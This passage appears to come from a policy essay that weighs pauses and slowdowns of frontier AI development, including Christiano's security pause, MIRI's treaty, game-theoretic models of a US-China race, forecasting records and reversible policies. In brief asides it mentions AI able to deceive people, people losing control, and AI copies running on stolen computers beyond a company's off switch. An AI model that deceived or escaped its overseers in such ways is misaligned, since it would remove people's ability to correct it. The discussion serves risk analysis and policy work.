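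Scientists have held back together before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They resumed under common guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year.

One objection is that people who defied their colleagues have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such action usually turns out well. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. He is also a poor precedent for a pivotal act, because he gave the public information and let it decide what to do, while a pivotal act would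 make the decision for the public.

### Where the two sides stand now

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, spent about two decades trying to find a safe way to build superhuman AI. MIRI (2025) says it has since turned to warning the public. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that even a joint international project shouldn't build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to make it safe. It compares such a project to a group of alchemists, who still couldn't turn lead into gold by working together.

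Critch objected to what the plan would do to the project and its rivals, while Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise that anyone could build the necessary AI safely. MIRI has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI writes in *Announcing* (2026) that a global halt is the only policy it has examined that doesn't carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

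Something closer to Critch's pivotal process has begun. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees of those four companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help them plan a slowdown. Two members of Congress have also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models or cut off customers on request or in a crisis. The bill would put emergency powers into law, much as Critch wanted, but a company's off switch would not stop a copy of its AI running on stolen computers abroad.

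## Slowing down, and deciding while the arguments are unsettled

Theft is also Paul Christiano's reason for wanting AI companies to slow down. In November 2026 he argued that they should stop improving their pretraining and reinforcement learning methods until they can keep them secret. Constantin quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." He estimates that fixing their security would take months, possibly 6 to 12.

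Christiano wants a pause now so that a later one remains possible. Once a rival had copied a company's methods, the company would have a strong reason to keep going even if its own AI looked dangerous. He singles out methods because they are much easier to steal than a data centre. A description of a better way to train AI might fit on a few pages.

Accounts differ on when Christiano's pause would end. Patel says it would end once security improves, while Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also wants alignment to be in a much better place. Companies could plausibly finish the security work within a year, but nobody can put a date on solving alignment, so requiring progress on alignment could turn a short pause into a very long one.

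Christiano admits that few people share his view, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If only those two companies paused, competitors could overtake them with their own research. But the two companies would lose less by pausing than they might think, because a lead that anyone can steal is worth little.

### Bans and longer delays

Other proposed pauses would last much longer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. MIRI's draft treaty would enforce a halt by limiting the size of training runs and monitoring large groups of AI chips.

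Any ban on superintelligence has to define it, and a definition based on abilities would identify a dangerous system only after someone had built it. Computing power is a more practical test because inspectors can measure it beforehand. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years and about 400 in five. A limit on chips would therefore get harder to enforce every year unless the ban also slowed research on training methods.

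AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, an international deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, presumably means that a country that broke the deal could expect to lose its data centres.

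Christiano wants companies to guard their research, whereas Plan A would publish it. Both could be right, because they describe different situations. Secrecy keeps a thief from racing ahead when there is no deal. If there were a deal, with inspectors watching the chips, publishing the research would leave nothing to steal and make it easier to see what everyone was doing. But if the deal collapsed, every country would enter the new race knowing the best methods.

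Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, also supports a global pause, ideally lasting decades, but he wants a backup in case governments can't agree to it. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would start as late as possible, so that they could study AI on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander criticises people who think such companies should stop on their own and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. His backup also needs the security that Christiano asks for, because a rival could otherwise steal the lead that makes the pause possible.

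### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a delay for a different purpose, to work out what kind of future is worth having. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, and then take the time to answer this question before doing anything irreversible. He calls this second stage the long reflection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill doubts that anything like it will happen, but treats it as an ideal to aim for.

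Ordinary life would go on in the meantime. People would postpone only steps that later generations could not reverse, such as giving control of the world to AI with fixed values. The economist Robin Hanson objects that somebody would have to stop everyone else from taking those steps, and that a world authority strong enough to do so might never give up its power.

This objection is serious for a reflection that covers every important choice, but weaker against delaying a single act that is hard to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while. The first settlers to reach a star system might be able to defend it indefinitely, so a rushed decision could be permanent. Cheating would also be hard to conceal, because accelerating even a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light would take about as much energy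 as the world now uses in eight hours.

### If rivals carry on

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would ignore it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

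An example shows how each could be right. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 10, and sharing the benefits after both sides hold back at 80. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing, even by only one side, also risks a catastrophe, which has a value of 0 for everyone. The table shows the government's expected value for each choice.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Race, if the rival holds back | Hold back, if the rival does too | Race, if the rival races | Hold back, if the rival races |
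|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 80 | 50 | 9 |
| 30% | 70 | 80 | 39 | 7 |

At a risk of 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore race and expect a payoff of 50, although each could have had 80 if both held back. At 30%, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but would still race if it expected the other to. With these numbers, a treaty becomes attractive once both governments think the risk is above 20%, and it lasts only while each can check on the other.

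*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds something similar in a more detailed model of the race. Adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the model could create conditions for cooperation. In both models, the outcome depends on how dangerous governments believe a race to be. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore make a treaty possible, and an official who dismissed the danger could rule one out.

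Companies in the same country have a similar problem. In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that any of their companies could slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and pushback from President Trump hinder a joint slowdown. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

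Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might reveal a dangerous system, but because the accord is voluntary, a company that slows down has little assurance that its competitors will too.

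### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei wants companies to keep training their models but improve them more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because AI was then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying it would have revealed little about alignment. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

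His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks the easiest of these would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still.

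A speed limit also needs a way to measure speed. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. If the law had set a limit of 1.5 times, the company could have been well within it or far over it, depending on the method. Limits on something easier to measure, such as the computing power a company uses for AI research, would be simpler to enforce but would reflect the danger less accurately.

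MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested almost the opposite in 2025. They argued that if companies improved their algorithms sooner, less would be left to discover once AI took over the research, so the fastest period would be less extreme. That could have worked while AI contributed little to research, but it is a poor reason to speed up now that AI may already be doubling the pace at one company, because faster progress would also bring forward the systems people are not ready to control.

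Any delay would also hold back the cures that superintelligence could bring. About 0.75% of people die each year, so on the crudest count a one-year pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk by far more than that. A pause would only delay the cures if safety research made no progress in the meantime. Fewer people would die because of the delay if laboratories and hospitals could do more with the AI they already have.

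### Which decisions can wait for better AI

Even a long pause would not give people time to settle everything. It may seem that they need only work on alignment, since an aligned superintelligence could solve the other problems and a misaligned one would make them irrelevant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a test for deciding when that is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave a problem for later unless

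- it will arrive before AI can help with it;
- the chance to deal with it will disappear before then; or
- work done now would make helpful AI available sooner, or to more people.

The search for new drugs mostly passes this test. If AI will soon be much better at finding them, extra human effort now will make little difference once that AI arrives, and the search can still be done later. But reform of the rules for testing drugs should start early, because legislatures can take years to change them and better AI may not speed that up much. The argument for waiting also assumes that AI will transform the search soon. If that took 30 years, waiting would let patients die for lack of drugs that humans could have found.

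An agreement between the United States and China to share power can't wait. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first, China has a 20% chance, and the winner gets all the power. Suppose each government also values power by the square root of its share, so four times as much power is worth only twice as much. They could agree in advance to split power 80 to 20 whoever wins.

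| | Value of gambling on the race | Value of a guaranteed share | Value of keeping the deal after winning | Value of breaking it after winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| China | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Both governments gain by signing an agreement while the result of the race is uncertain, but once one of them has won, it gains by taking everything. So they have to sign before the race is over, and they need some way to hold the winner to its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such promises are very hard to make credible, though AI might help. This argument would also fail if either government wanted complete control for its own sake.

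The test therefore supports different policies depending on how fast AI advances. Governments may have time for only a few simple promises if superintelligence is a year away, but with 20 years they can design new institutions and replace the ones that don't work.

### How past forecasts fared

These decisions would be easier if people could predict when AI advances will arrive. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

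| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
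| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Leaders of AI companies came closest, but were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, people should have expected it in 6 to 18 months. He had been more optimistic than most forecasters about AI's progress on FrontierMath, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He also predicted that the leading companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

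These results are good evidence that forecasters should have expected faster progress in software, but the misses aren't independent. Todd traces many of his own to one mistake, which was to assume a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. People who have since corrected that mistake may not make it again, so it would be wrong to assume every forecast is still too slow.

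The forecasting record is much weaker evidence about how soon AI will transform the physical world, because most of the questions were about tests, revenue or the use of software. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The decades view predicts this, but Yudkowsky also expects an ordinary economy until superintelligence exists, and people who expect change over years think factories and laboratories will take time to catch up. The lack of large economic effects by 2026 is therefore little help in choosing between the three views.

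Some forecasts about machines in the real world have instead been too early. In 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Someone who had learned only from the software record would have predicted an even earlier date.

### Plans for early and late arrival

Small errors in measuring how fast AI research is accelerating can move the expected date of superintelligence by years. Mowshowitz warns that a plan can fail in two ways when nobody knows the date. It can take too long, since superintelligence could arrive in 2027. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate has this problem. A plan can also assume that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they come later. For example, campaigners could stake their credibility on a disaster in 2027 and find that nobody listens to them in 2030.

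The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends what he calls responsible scepticism. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly but doubts that it will soon automate its own research, become superintelligent and transform the world. One of his reasons is that such changes are rare, so people should demand strong evidence before expecting one. But he admits that the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favour the people he doubts. In 2022, for example, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025.

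Williams concludes that no sceptical argument he knows is decisive, and that the best ones show only that the change will be slower, smaller or more uneven than enthusiasts expect. Sceptics therefore have to plan for the possibility that they are wrong. He is right, but what to do this year also depends on how soon powerful AI is expected. A government that expects it in 20 years can train inspectors and test new laws before it needs them, while one that expects it next year may have to act with the staff and powers it already has.

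According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the American research institute RAND recommends that the United States respond to this kind of uncertainty by keeping its "freedom of action", which means paying now for things that would be useful under several strategies. These include AI safety research, ways to monitor AI development and verify agreements, reformed security agencies, and crisis plans. The right strategy would then depend on what people learn about five questions.

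| If it turns out that | The case grows for |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI is close | Buying time and building defences |
| People and advanced AI can live together stably | Building and deploying it |
| Countries can cooperate to restrain AI | A verified global halt, or another cooperative plan |
| One country can gain and keep a decisive strategic advantage | Acting alone |
| Countries can suppress rivals' AI programmes | Deterring those programmes, and destroying them if necessary |

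In a separate RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a narrower strategy of taking measures to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

Preparing several options makes sense when nobody knows which will be needed, but some options expire or conflict with others. A country that builds AI as fast as possible to keep the option of dominance may convince its rivals that it will never accept a halt. If Christiano is right about theft, each advance that companies fail to protect also makes a later halt less likely to work. Continuing at full speed while waiting for more evidence therefore risks losing the option of a halt. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts,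 headlights or brakes.

### What could be undone

Even without knowing how fast AI will transform the world, we can compare policies by asking which mistakes people could later correct. Companies could race, or they could immediately stop improving their most advanced AI. Alternatively, governments could prepare for a pause by improving security, training inspectors and agreeing in advance on the test results or events that would trigger it.

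| Policy | If change takes months | If it takes years | If it takes decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Perhaps nothing, because people could lose control before they react | Companies could withdraw a dangerous model, but could not take back stolen methods | People could change most bad rules and uses, but could not take back stolen methods |
| Pause immediately | People could lift the pause, but could not bring back those who died waiting or be sure of regaining a lead | The same, though cures would have taken longer to arrive anyway | People could lift it at little cost, but might refuse to pause again |
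| Prepare a pause with agreed triggers | Much, but only if the trigger comes early enough | Most mistakes, if governments act on the trigger | Nearly everything, since the main cost is preparation that nobody has needed yet |

Racing looks worst on this test if change takes months, because the mistake could be permanent. An immediate pause also does irreversible harm, and Bostrom's warnings about badly designed pauses apply to it, but humanity would survive most of those failures and could try something else. If change takes decades, there is little reason to pause immediately, because most firms have hardly begun to use existing AI and the dangerous systems may be far off. Of the three policies, only preparing for a pause is reasonable at every speed, though in the fastest case its success depends on the trigger for the pause.

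MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking the start of an intelligence explosion by a milestone such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. At Anthropic, Claude led less than 1% of research and development work in February 2026 and more than 26% by August. Its share would pass half in about February 2027 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, or would have passed half in October 2026 if it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies.

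Leading a piece of work can mean doing only part of it, so the true date could be much later. But a government that needs six months to act would have to start well before the trigger, and on these figures it may already be late. If the months view is right, governments would do better to start with Christiano's pause on new methods and negotiate the other triggers during the pause. If the evidence then pointed to years or decades, they could let companies resume once their security was good enough.
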